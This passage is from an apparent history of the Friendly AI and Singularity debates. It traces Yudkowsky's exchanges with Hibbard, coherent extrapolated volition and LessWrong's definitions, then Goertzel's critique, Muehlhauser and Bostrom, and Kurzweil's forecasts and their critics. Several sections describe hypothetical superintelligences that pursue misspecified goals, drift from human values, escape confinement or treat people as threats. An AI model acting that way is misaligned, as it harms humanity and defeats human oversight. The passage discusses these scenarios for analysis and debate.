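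By 2006 the example had changed from mannequins to smiley faces, and Yudkowsky suggested in a draft book chapter that Hibbard's machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of them. Hibbard replied that this scenario was self-contradictory, because a machine intelligent enough to take over the galaxy could not be too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human being. Yudkowsky agreed that it could tell them apart, but asked whether it would put them in different categories. If its training examples included three smiling people labelled as good, and a number of dogs, cats and boats labelled as bad, the labels would fit "smiling people" but also "anything shaped like a smile". A machine that had learned the second category would count a smiley face as good without making a mistake by its own standard.

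Yudkowsky calculated in *Magical Categories* that a black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. Each image can be either a smile or not, which gives 2^(2^65,536) ways to classify them all. Any realistic set of examples leaves most of these possibilities open, and the machine's method of generalizing determines which one it learns. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story, which he warned might not be true, about an army program trained to detect tanks in photographs. It learned to detect cloudy days instead, because all the pictures of tanks had been taken in cloudy weather.

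Hibbard replied that people largely agree about what a human being is, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the same category. In his 2004 version, the machine would keep updating its idea of happiness with people's approval. This is a reasonable answer to the smiley-face objection. Yudkowsky had shown that examples alone do not determine a category, but not that a machine would choose a disastrous one, so he went too far in 2003 when he called Hibbard's design "invariably fatal".

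Better recognition does not help with the drug, however, because people who take it really do show every sign of happiness. Yudkowsky added in *Magical Categories* that a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile might wire people's faces into a permanent one. Hibbard (2012) later admitted in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that his machine would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. This error was very close to the one Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2003 with the drug, though Hibbard still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong and now considered it "moot".

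### What Yudkowsky gave up

Yudkowsky soon stopped defending his own design. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) replaced its account of what a Friendly AI should aim for. During the argument over smiley faces in June 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that he no longer espoused the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI* and that it was "a legitimate example of what not to do". Hibbard was sure that Yudkowsky had not repudiated everything in the book. Yudkowsky replied that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it he would still call correct, except perhaps a derivation of a standard result in statistics. He still stood by some of its criticisms of other people's methods.

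By 2003, Yudkowsky had become more pessimistic about how hard it would be to make an AI Friendly. In 2001, *What is Friendly AI?* had estimated that this would take little effort compared with creating AI at all. He now called it "very hard" to find a model that worked. He wrote that a finished theory would have to be expressed entirely in terms of things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations it knows how to perform. The 2001 design did not meet this standard, because it relied on terms such as "programmers' intentions" without saying how a machine would compute them.

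Yudkowsky also recognized Hibbard's mistake as one he had made himself. In 2006 he wrote that for some years he had judged how stupid a machine's action was by how far it departed from his own purposes. His 2001 book shows a trace of this. It discusses an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into a computer, killing everyone. He wrote that the example is frightening because everyone in the audience knows that this is unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood human judgement might avoid it without any compromise in its design. Hibbard gave much the same answer about the smiley faces.

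## Friendly AI is redefined and spreads, 2004 to 2014

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2001 book was mainly about how to build an AI that could correct its own goals. His 2004 essay, which replaced the book's account of those goals, separated the engineering from its purpose: "Friendliness is the end; FAI theory is the means." FAI (Friendly AI) theory covered engineering problems such as keeping a goal intact while a machine rewrites its own code, and Friendliness was what the engineers wanted the machine to achieve. He compared this to the difference between explaining a Boeing 747 and explaining why you want to fly to London.

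This changed the meaning of "Friendliness" to a standard for judging what a machine brings about, whatever its design. In 2001 the right design had almost been enough, since a machine that wanted to learn could recover from mistakes in what its programmers told it. Yudkowsky now wrote that a project could solve every technical problem and still fail by giving the machine a bad aim. One of his examples was Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which robots protect people from all harm but care nothing for their liberty.

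Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the standard, meaning roughly the wishes people would share if they knew more and thought better. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. An AI that gave Fred box A would do what he asked but wouldn't get him the diamond he wanted.

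The AI would extrapolate, or predict, how people's wishes would change under four conditions. If people knew more, they would ask for the right box. If they thought faster, they might see an easier way to get what they wanted. The AI would also consider what they would want if they were more like the people they wished to be, and if they had "grown up farther together", since people change their minds by living and arguing with others. The third condition matters when a person's motives conflict. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says Steve has to be stopped from hurting others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky therefore did not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

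Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far to trust such a prediction. "Spread" is uncertainty about what a person would want. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

Wishes are coherent when many people's volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and no strong disagreement counters them. A weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. His example was an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. He thought this might not justify filling people's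 lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

CEV was meant to be only the AI's starting procedure. The AI would use it to work out what code humanity would want it to run, and would then replace itself with that code, which might not be an AI at all. Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused this starting procedure with a permanent "Nice Place to Live", and that his rules about degrees of agreement belonged mostly to the latter. If the starting procedure required compromise, people would have to compromise even to remove that requirement. He left both the rules and the correction in the text.

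That June, Yudkowsky added on a mailing list that if the system worked, decisions about the AI's code would come from the collective volition itself, not from a separate agent trying to satisfy it. The machine in his scheme was a way for humanity to carry out a decision it had not yet made, whereas Good had imagined a docile machine that advised its owners.

### Whose wishes, and do they agree?

The extrapolation would include everyone alive and give the programmers no more weight than anyone else. To defend this, Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence and sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. They would ignore advice to adopt his values, just as he would ignore advice to implement the Qur'an. The best advice either side might accept from the other was to distrust their present selves and extrapolate the volition of all humanity. This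 is a good argument among people who doubt their own moral judgement, but it gives someone certain of a doctrine no reason to follow that advice. Yudkowsky also admitted that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different futures.

Christian Rovner, a member of the mailing list, worried about how minorities would fare. Yudkowsky had called it "a real possibility" that 80% of people would turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation and might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. But he refused to include a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. Rovner preferred to let each person's own volition govern that person's life. Yudkowsky replied that a collective procedure could later choose that arrangement, but an individual one could never undo itself, so any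 mistake in its rules would be permanent. This argument supports starting with the collective procedure only if the majority can be trusted to give power away.

As a safeguard, Yudkowsky suggested that the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. The programmers could switch the system off but not steer it, and after a veto they could try another definition, up to three in all. That would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future. A judge could recognize a solar system full of smiley faces as a failure, but would have trouble telling moral progress from moral collapse, because a good future might also look terrible. Yudkowsky pointed out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

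Nobody knows whether people's wishes would converge. Yudkowsky expected better knowledge to remove disagreements that rest on factual mistakes. He also thought hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side in a conflict hates the other. The wishes of people like Gandhi, who loved everyone, would instead add up. But knowledge could also create disagreements, by showing people that they had agreed only because they misunderstood the consequences. He accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent, in which case the AI was supposed to fail visibly and safely instead of forcing an answer.

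Yudkowsky called computing any of this "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless" for ordinary programming. He relied on a generally intelligent AI that would learn to make the predictions, and he thought approximate ones might be enough. For instance, the AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with a proposition, without knowing how any one person would vote. He had a less complete answer to the worry that a detailed enough model of a person would itself be a person, and suggested asking him again in a year.

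The essay did not say how to build such an AI. Yudkowsky had set a standard in 2003 that a finished theory would mention only things a machine could sense or compute. By that standard, CEV described a goal but was not yet a theory. He considered arguments about what CEV would produce a distraction, and charged members of his mailing list $10 for 48 hours' permission to have them. Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes CEV as something to do with an extremely advanced AI only if you are "extremely confident" that you can align it on complicated targets.

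### The coin-flip machine

Once the term referred to outcomes, people could ask whether an AI that did good by luck was Friendly. Contributors to the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site that formed around Yudkowsky's writing, argued about this in 2009 and 2010 on the talk page of the article *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. The article defined a Friendly AI as an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with broad abilities like a person's, "that has a positive rather than negative effect on humanity". A contributor called Anonym objected that this definition ignored why humanity had benefited and "how easily it might have turned out differently". Zack M. Davis agreed to change the sentence, but Vladimir Nesov restored the original wording and argued that the impossibility of achieving a good outcome by luck was "a conclusion down the road, not definition".

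Anonym then described an AI that flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the AI destroys humanity, and if it lands tails, the AI solves an open mathematical conjecture. Either way, it then destroys itself. Anonym wrote that under the restored definition this AI would be a Friendly AI whenever the coin landed tails, and that this made the term useless.

Nesov replied that people should judge a system by what they expect from it, because what will actually happen "is not a property of our system", and that before the flip this one was bad on balance. Anonym answered that this was the point, since the definition mentioned only the effect. Nesov called the wording a simplification and invited improvements that would not make it harder to understand. Neither of them would have switched the machine on, so by then they disagreed almost entirely about wording.

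The case separates three senses of "Friendly AI":

| Sense | The coin-flip machine, after tails |
|---|---|
| Good result: an AI that in fact benefits humanity | Friendly, if only slightly |
| Reliable design: an AI that its builders have good reason to expect to benefit humanity | Not Friendly, since it had a 50% chance of killing everyone |
| Field of study: research on how to build such an AI | The question does not arise |

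The first two senses also differ in the opposite case, where a very well-designed machine causes a disaster through a one-in-a-million fault and so is Friendly by design but not by result. Anonym's sense is more useful to anyone deciding whether to build a machine, because they must decide before they can know the result.

The wiki did not settle on that sense. For a time the article gave two meanings, a general one for any AGI with a positive effect and a specific one for the designs that Yudkowsky thought were the only ones likely to have such an effect. The later version, LessWrong Wiki's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, defines a Friendly AI as a superintelligence "that produces good, beneficial outcomes rather than harmful ones", which again leaves out reliability. It also allows "Friendly AI" as shorthand for the field, and describes the field's open problems as those that people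 must solve to build a Friendly AI but plausibly need not solve to build a superintelligence with random values. One example is how a machine can trust a successor that reasons the same way, given known limits on what a formal system can prove about itself.

In this version, an AI could be neither Friendly nor Unfriendly. Some AIs were too weak to be superintelligences, and others might do good or harm depending on who used them. A dangerous machine on course to make itself Friendly was called "Proto-Friendly".

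### The capital letter

Davis also wanted the wiki to write "unFriendly" with a capital F, to show that it meant the opposite of the technical term "Friendly". Nesov thought this was a little too much, and doubted that the spelling was "an actual problem worth caring about". A contributor called Wedrifid thought the lower-case spelling conveyed the kind of mistake that "could well leave humanity extinct". Davis recalled on the LessWrong talk page that he had asked Yudkowsky at a meetup, and that Yudkowsky preferred the capital.

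Readers who take "unfriendly" literally will look for hostility, but the danger Yudkowsky described was a machine that kills people as a side effect of doing something else. Taking "friendly" literally may also lead readers to trust a machine because it has a pleasant manner. The LessWrong Wiki therefore stated that a Friendly AI need not be "personable, compassionate, or fun to hang out with", or even sentient.

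A capital letter was a weak way to mark the distinction, though, since nobody can hear it in speech and editors tend to remove it. By January 2013, Wikipedia's article *Friendly artificial intelligence* used lower case throughout its definition. It also combined two of the senses above, first defining a friendly AI as one with "a positive rather than negative effect on humanity", then saying that Yudkowsky had coined the term for agents that "reliably implement human values".

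### In a textbook and two critiques

The term had reached computer science students by 2009, when Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discussed it in the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's leading textbook. MIRI, as Yudkowsky's institute was later called, quotes the passage in its post *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*. The passage credits Yudkowsky with the view that designers should build in friendliness from the start, but recognize that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns. They should therefore find a way for AI systems to develop "under a system of checks and balances", with goals that stay friendly.

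In this passage, Russell and Norvig keep Yudkowsky's concern with goals that survive change but alter other parts of his idea. They describe friendliness as "a desire not to harm humans", which a machine could satisfy by doing nothing. Their phrase "checks and balances" suggests institutions that restrain one another, whereas Yudkowsky had wanted a machine that would seek to correct its own mistakes.

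*The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* brought the term to readers of The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society. It said the writings of the "Friendly AI" theorists were far removed from the practical work of building moral machines. It also said that they thought robots "just as likely to be benevolent as malevolent". This misread Yudkowsky, at least, who had denied that machines would be malevolent in the way humans are but still expected most of them to be dangerous. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he called an unFriendly AI "the default case" if an AI began to improve itself rapidly.

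Yudkowsky contributed a chapter called "Friendly Artificial Intelligence" to *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of academic essays with replies. He distinguished philosophical failure, in which designers choose the wrong target, from technical failure, in which the system doesn't work as they expect outside the conditions they tested. The philosopher Colin Allen, who co-wrote a book on moral machines, replied that this was hard to fault but of no more practical use than telling an investor to buy low and sell high.

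Allen noted that the chapter cited nothing more recent than 2004, although several researchers had since proposed specific designs for well-behaved machines. He also objected that Yudkowsky asked readers to "flash forward" to superhuman AI without saying how it would come about. Engineers start from existing systems, test them and refine them, so the risks might be different if superhuman AI grew out of self-driving cars than if it grew out of military robots. This criticism is fair if the chapter is read as a guide to building AI, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between the two failures, since a team that starts from a self-driving car can also choose the wrong goal or trust its tests too much.

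### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel was a critic with closer ties to the Singularity Institute. He had held the title of its director of research, and in 2008 it had helped to fund OpenCog, the open-source project he led to build an AGI. In October 2010, after commenters told him that building an AGI without a proof of Friendliness amounted to killing everyone, he wrote an essay attacking what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that work towards advanced AGI without a "provably non-dangerous" design is highly likely to end the human race. IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, also carried the essay.

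Goertzel wrote that people at the institute often called such a design "Friendly AI". This usage requires proof, which makes it an extreme form of the reliable-design sense. But he also used "friendly" more loosely, for a mind that is well disposed towards people, even if no one has proved that it is. He wrote, for example, of an AGI that was "apparently but not provably human-friendly".

He said he had never seen a clear argument for the Scary Idea, so he assembled one from four claims:

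1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon lose its respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people could not stop it.
4. Unless the AGI was provably Friendly to begin with, a hard takeoff would very probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

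Goertzel found the first claim plausible and doubted the rest. Human values had already changed a great deal and taken many forms, which suggested to him that they were robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after gradual progress to an AGI that was obviously as intelligent as a very clever person. He saw no way yet to estimate how often a takeoff from a seemingly friendly machine would end badly.

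He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. Any proof would depend on current physics, which might change, and on a precise definition of safety, which nobody had. He thought CEV was a great science-fiction idea but "incredibly infeasible". He preferred to build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study their ethics as well as their abilities, and then decide whether to go further.

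Goertzel's strongest point was that "something scary is possible" does not mean that it is likely. Yudkowsky had claimed more than possibility, however. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he predicted that a machine built with "shallow insights" would change itself haphazardly until its values had drifted, and would then become capable enough to fix them permanently. He thought the argument would still hold if this took two years instead of a week. That partly answers Goertzel's doubts about speed, but the argument gives no probability.

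Even if extinction is not "highly likely", the risk could still be too high to accept. Someone who puts the chance of a hard takeoff at 50%, and the chance that one would be fatal at 50%, gets a 25% chance of extinction. That is much lower than the Scary Idea claims but much higher than most people would accept. Goertzel replied that delay kills people too, because advanced AGI could cure diseases and protect people against other dangerous technologies. He joked that avoiding AGI for speculative reasons would be "killing my grandma". His case for going ahead therefore holds only if the risk is small or the alternatives are very bad, and his doubts about the four claims establish neither.

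### "Why We Need Friendly AI"

Goertzel listed Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, among the experts who did not accept the Scary Idea. Three years later Bostrom co-wrote *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014), which presented the term to readers of the popular philosophy journal *Think*. His coauthor, Luke Muehlhauser, was by then executive director of Yudkowsky's institute. Muehlhauser had already used the same vocabulary for older work when, blogging as lukeprog, he listed Good's 1959 lecture under the need for human-friendly goals.

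Muehlhauser and Bostrom argued that a superintelligent machine with almost any goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would want the resources that people depend on and would recognize people as a threat to its plans. People would have to outwit it to keep it confined, and other teams would soon build their own machines with less care. Their article described a Friendly AI as one with human or "at least humane" values encoded in its goals. They did not mention proof or say that every other design would almost surely be fatal, so Bostrom could recommend Friendly AI and still reject the Scary Idea.

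They also saw a danger in giving machines our present values. If the ancient Greeks had given machines theirs, the machines would have preserved slavery. One proposed solution, they wrote, was to give machines a method for working out what we would value if we had more knowledge and wisdom and "were more the people we wished to be". This is recognizably Yudkowsky's proposal, though they did not name it. They left out coherence, and wrote about "our values" as if everyone's would turn out the same.

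Boyles and Joaquin (2020), in *Why friendly AIs won't be that friendly*, were more pessimistic. They objected that programmers would have to specify endlessly many conditions of the form "if people knew this", and that nobody can say which values are better than our present ones. They also argued that what people would value under other conditions does not establish what is ideal.

The objection about endless conditions is weakest against Yudkowsky's version, in which the AI predicts from a model of people's minds and nobody has to write the conditions out. The gap between what people would choose and what would be ideal is harder to close. Yudkowsky did not try to close it, and wrote that "a CEV has no moral authority". He wanted to give people what they would choose, and accepted that they might choose badly. But Muehlhauser and Bostrom wanted the machine's values to improve, as human values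 had since the Greeks. If better-informed people could still be wrong, even a perfect prediction of their wishes would not guarantee any improvement.

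## Kurzweil's Singularity and the organisations that took the name, 2001 to 2012

Most people learned the word "Singularity" from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who in 1976 introduced a machine that read printed text aloud for blind people. His work as an inventor led him to forecasting. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) explained that he realized in the 1970s that most inventions fail because of bad timing, so an inventor has to design for the world that will exist when the product is ready.

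Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) defines the Singularity as technological change so fast and deep that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". His 2005 book defines it as a future period in which such change leaves human life "irreversibly transformed". Both definitions concern the speed of change and its effects, as Stiegler's had in 1989. They don't mention a superhuman mind, although Kurzweil expected such minds to bring the change about.

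### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil argued that evolution speeds itself up and that technology continues this process. Each stage supplies better tools for making the next. Engineers, for example, use today's computers to design tomorrow's. People also spend more on a technology as it becomes more useful. Each method eventually reaches its limits, so its progress follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. But Kurzweil claimed that a new method takes over when the old one levels off, and the overall trend continues.

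His main example was computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by the speed that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. They used five successive methods: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years until 1966, and about one year by 2001. He expected the shrinking of transistors, the trend known as Moore's law, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. The curve he fitted to the data was

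calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

where y is the year. On this formula, the doubling time is about 14 months in 2000 and 8 months in 2045. It keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

Kurzweil explained the curve with a simple model. He assumed that the power of computers depends on how much people know about building them, and that people gain this knowledge at a rate proportional to the computing power they have. These assumptions give ordinary exponential growth. He then added exponentially growing spending on computers, which makes the growth rate itself rise. The result is an exponential of an exponential, which never becomes infinite. If spending rose in proportion to computing power instead of at a fixed yearly rate, the same model would give hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite at a finite time and is therefore a true mathematical singularity.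 Kurzweil did not claim that this would happen, and wrote in 2005 that growth rates "will still be finite".

Kurzweil also claimed, more boldly, that the rate of progress in general doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The arithmetic works if each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. But nobody has a unit for measuring progress as a whole, so this figure is much less secure than the one for computers.

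### Where the year 2045 comes from

Kurzweil gave two main dates. The first is 2029. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test by then, meaning that people talking to it could not tell it from a human. He thought $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain by about 2020. He expected the software to come from brain scanning, which would give researchers working models of every region of the brain by the mid-2020s.

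The second date, 2045, is when Kurzweil expected the Singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he assumed that 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to do what one brain does, so ten billion people would have a combined capacity of 10^26 calculations per second. He compared that total with the capacity of all the computers that people would build in a year.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
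|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10^17 to 10^20 | 10^26 |
| World spending on computing in a year | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Calculations per second added in a year | 10^26 to 10^29 | 10^35 |
| Multiple of all human brains | 1 to 1,000 | 1 billion |

Kurzweil wrote that the early 2030s would not be the Singularity, because the computation he expected by then "does not yet correspond to a profound expansion of our intelligence". He set the date at 2045, when he expected computation to reach a billion times human capacity, which he considered enough. He chose that threshold himself, and the curve itself does not change at that point.

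AI Impacts' reconstruction of the argument, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, found no clear reason for choosing a billion as the threshold. Machines that matched all of humanity might already be disruptive, so the figure makes more sense as an upper bound. A threshold of a thousand would have given a date in the 2030s. The estimate of the brain's computation matters less. If a brain needs a thousand times more, as Kurzweil thought a detailed simulation might, the date is only about seven years later at the growth rates he expected.

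The 2045 date depends on those growth rates. Starting from the lower figure for the early 2030s, the amount of computation $1,000 buys would have to grow a billionfold by 2045. That requires thirty doublings in at most fifteen years, or one every six months. At one doubling a year, roughly the pace Kurzweil reported in 2005, it would take until the 2060s. His 2001 formula does not reach 10^26 until about 2049.

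The calculation also leaves out software and does not date any particular event. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) called the merger of people and technology "just the precursor" to the Singularity, which would come when machines redesigned themselves too fast for unenhanced people to follow. Yet his book describes the Singularity as the "culmination" of that merger. Under either description, the Singularity could happen well before or after 2045, whatever computers cost.

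### Kurzweil and Vinge compared

Kurzweil quoted Vinge's 1993 paper at length in his book and presented himself as working on the same subject, but their accounts differ on most of the main points.

| | Vinge | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The creation of superhuman intelligence | Accelerating technology, once computation has vastly expanded intelligence |
| How sudden it is | Possibly a matter of hours | Smooth, though abrupt to unenhanced people |
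| Whether people can foresee the aftermath | Mostly not | In outline, with difficulty |
| What happens to people | The human era ends | They merge with machines and civilization stays human |
| When | 2005 to 2030 | 2045 |

On the first point, the same event could meet Vinge's main condition but not Kurzweil's. This would happen if a laboratory built a single superhuman machine in 2028 and kept it from affecting anything.

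Vinge and Kurzweil disagreed less about foresight than their wording suggests, since Vinge also made guesses about what would follow the Singularity. Kurzweil said he had found it hard to see past the event horizon in the 1980s, but after twenty years of thought he believed people could make "meaningful statements" about life beyond it. Readers often missed this. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves opened a 2011 article by attributing to both Vinge and Kurzweil the view that the new intelligence would be so incomprehensible that "we cannot even rationally guess" its effects on our lives (quoted in the MetaFilter discussion *The Singularity and the economy*, 2011). That is the strongest form of Vinge's claim, and Kurzweil had rejected it. By 2024 Kurzweil sounded more like Vinge, saying in an interview carried by NZ Herald that "we can't anticipate" something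 millions of times more powerful than the brain.

Kurzweil and Vinge's disagreement about people is partly about wording. Kurzweil imagined billions of robots the size of blood cells entering the brain through its capillaries and linking it to computers. The machine part of each mind would keep doubling in power while the biological part stayed the same, until nearly all thinking was artificial. He insisted that such minds would be human "even if they are not biological", though Vinge could have called the same world posthuman.

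In 2001 Kurzweil discussed whether people alive today would become these minds or be replaced by them. In his first example, someone scans his brain while he sleeps and runs a copy on a computer. The copy remembers growing up in Queens and insists that it is Ray Kurzweil. If someone then tells the original that nobody needs his old brain any more, he will object, because he is still there. In the second example, surgeons replace his neurons with electronic ones, a few at a time. He feels like the same man after every operation, and his friends agree, yet the outcome is the same as copying him and destroying the original. Kurzweil noted that the body constantly replaces its own particles anyway, and concluded only that the issue was not easy. If gradual replacement does destroy the person, the merger with machines he described is much closer to the end of the human era than he made it sound.

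### Modis, milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil also published graphs meant to show that acceleration is much older than computing. They plot how long ago each major event happened against the time until the next one. By his dates, two billion years passed between the origin of life and the first complex cells, but only fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The events fall close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

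Kurzweil anticipated the objection that somebody has to choose the events, and combined fifteen lists from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Two of the lists were by Theodore Modis, who also grouped the entries into 28 "canonical milestones" that Kurzweil used for another graph.

Combining lists of milestones averages out the quirks of individual authors, but it cannot remove a bias they all share. Everyone who makes such a list knows far more about recent events than ancient ones and is likely to divide the recent ones more finely. A list from 1900 would also have had many milestones from the preceding decades, many of which later lists omit. Other ways of counting give different results. Scientific American's sceptical article *Singularity Schtick* mentions the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who found that the rate of innovation had peaked in 1873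 or 1916, depending on the measure.

Kurzweil said his graphs of milestones showed only that there had been acceleration, and he did not use them to predict anything. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the straight line into the future, Kurzweil called the result "utterly invalid", because a line on that kind of graph cannot be continued past the present. The graphs' weaknesses therefore do not affect his 2045 date.

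Modis's other objection, that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential, does affect Kurzweil's calculation. He argued that real growth is better described by a logistic function, or S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off, as oil production in the United States did. Kurzweil often wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", after which growth becomes explosive. Modis replied that if the curve is logistic, a quantity at the knee has only about a hundredfold growth left. Kurzweil's calculation requires a billionfold increase after the early 2030s alone.

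Kurzweil agreed that each method follows an S-curve, but thought a succession of new methods would keep the total growing. He put the physical limits of computing far above what his forecast for 2045 required. His answer fits the past century, when a new method replaced the old one four times, but four successes are not much evidence for a law, and the succession could itself turn out to be a large S-curve. Kurzweil conceded part of this to Kelly in 2006, writing that anyone who extends an exponential must check that new methods are available and "will not saturate". The law of accelerating returns therefore cannot guarantee the forecast, which depends on engineering judgements about particular technologies.

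### Allen's complexity brake

Allen and Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *Technology Review* in October 2011, the week of that year's Singularity Summit in New York, according to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, according to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 without a massive acceleration of science.

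They expected the opposite because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage the economist Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they wrote that deeper study of a natural system usually demands "more and more specialized knowledge" and more complicated theories. Evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job, whereas a computer contains billions of identical transistors. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their conclusion that understanding the brain "is getting harder as we learn more".

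In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying, since he cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil said he had written the book to answer critics who had been saying since 1999 that software was "stuck in the mud" and the brain was too complicated.

In the book, Kurzweil answered that the brain's design is simpler than the brain itself. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but it is so repetitive that it compresses to between 30 and 100 million, and only about half of that describes the brain. Kurzweil pointed out that this was less than the program for Microsoft Word. The genome describes the basic wiring of the cerebellum only once, for instance, and the growing brain repeats the pattern billions of times. Researchers could therefore model a region without copying every connection.

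This weakens the argument from complexity, since much of the variety Allen and Greaves pointed to may be repetition or noise. But a short description can be very hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, and reading them does not make anyone a good player. The genome also works only inside a living cell, which carries out much of the process of building a brain from it. As evidence that understanding would come in time, Kurzweil cited the yearly doubling of brain-scan resolution and database size. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that this confused collecting data with gaining insight, which he thought grew much more slowly.

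Linden and Allen made the stronger case about neuroscience, but the dispute mattered less to the forecast than either side assumed. The language models of the 2020s learned mainly from text, and their builders did not need a detailed account of the brain. Allen and Greaves had listed building a mind from scratch as one possible route, and the complexity brake has little bearing on that route. Kurzweil could claim some credit for having told Kelly in 2006 that brain research had not so far been a major source of AI methods, and that he used it mainly as "an existence proof" that the software was possible.

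### "Not yet"

Critics have often called the Singularity "the rapture of the nerds", after the Christian belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven before the end of the world. Fisher and Severini list writers who accused Kurzweil of making religious arguments, from the newspaper columnist Alex Beam in 2005 to Bostrom in 2014.

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci developed the comparison in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. He argued that Kurzweil, Moravec and others had inherited a pattern from ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, whose writers felt trapped in a corrupt world and expected to live in a perfect new one in purified bodies. In the modern version, the human body is the problem, and people escape it by moving their minds into machines.

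Much in Kurzweil's book supports this reading. He divided the history of the universe into six epochs, beginning with physics and chemistry. In the fifth, people merge with technology. In the sixth, "The Universe Wakes Up", intelligence spreads from Earth and turns ordinary matter into computers. He called this the universe's "ultimate destiny".

Kurzweil did not seem to mind the comparison with religion much. He grew up in a Unitarian church that studied one religion after another, and he wrote that his family's real religion was "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas". When the makers of a documentary asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." He argued that evolution produces ever more intelligence, beauty and love, which people believe God has without limit, and so moves towards God without ever getting there.

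But Kurzweil presented the Singularity itself as something people could work out from evidence. His book defines a "singularitarian" as someone who "understands the Singularity" and has thought about what it means for their own life. This definition dropped Yudkowsky's requirement that Singularitarians work to bring the event about, but the word "understands" assumes that the Singularity is real, so the definition excludes anyone who doubts it.

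Kurzweil's forecast could resemble a religious hope and still be right, but the resemblance is a reason to check for wishful thinking. His date of 2045 shows little sign of it, although he may have wanted an early one, since he was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, and had co-written a book subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. His own figures would have let him announce the Singularity for the early 2030s, and he chose a threshold that put it off for more than a decade. No graph of computer prices, however, could support his claim about the destiny of the universe.

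### The Summits and Singularity University

Kurzweil's book made the word "Singularity" useful to organisations. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in May 2006, with Kurzweil as the main speaker. The Summit became an annual conference, held in California and New York until 2012.

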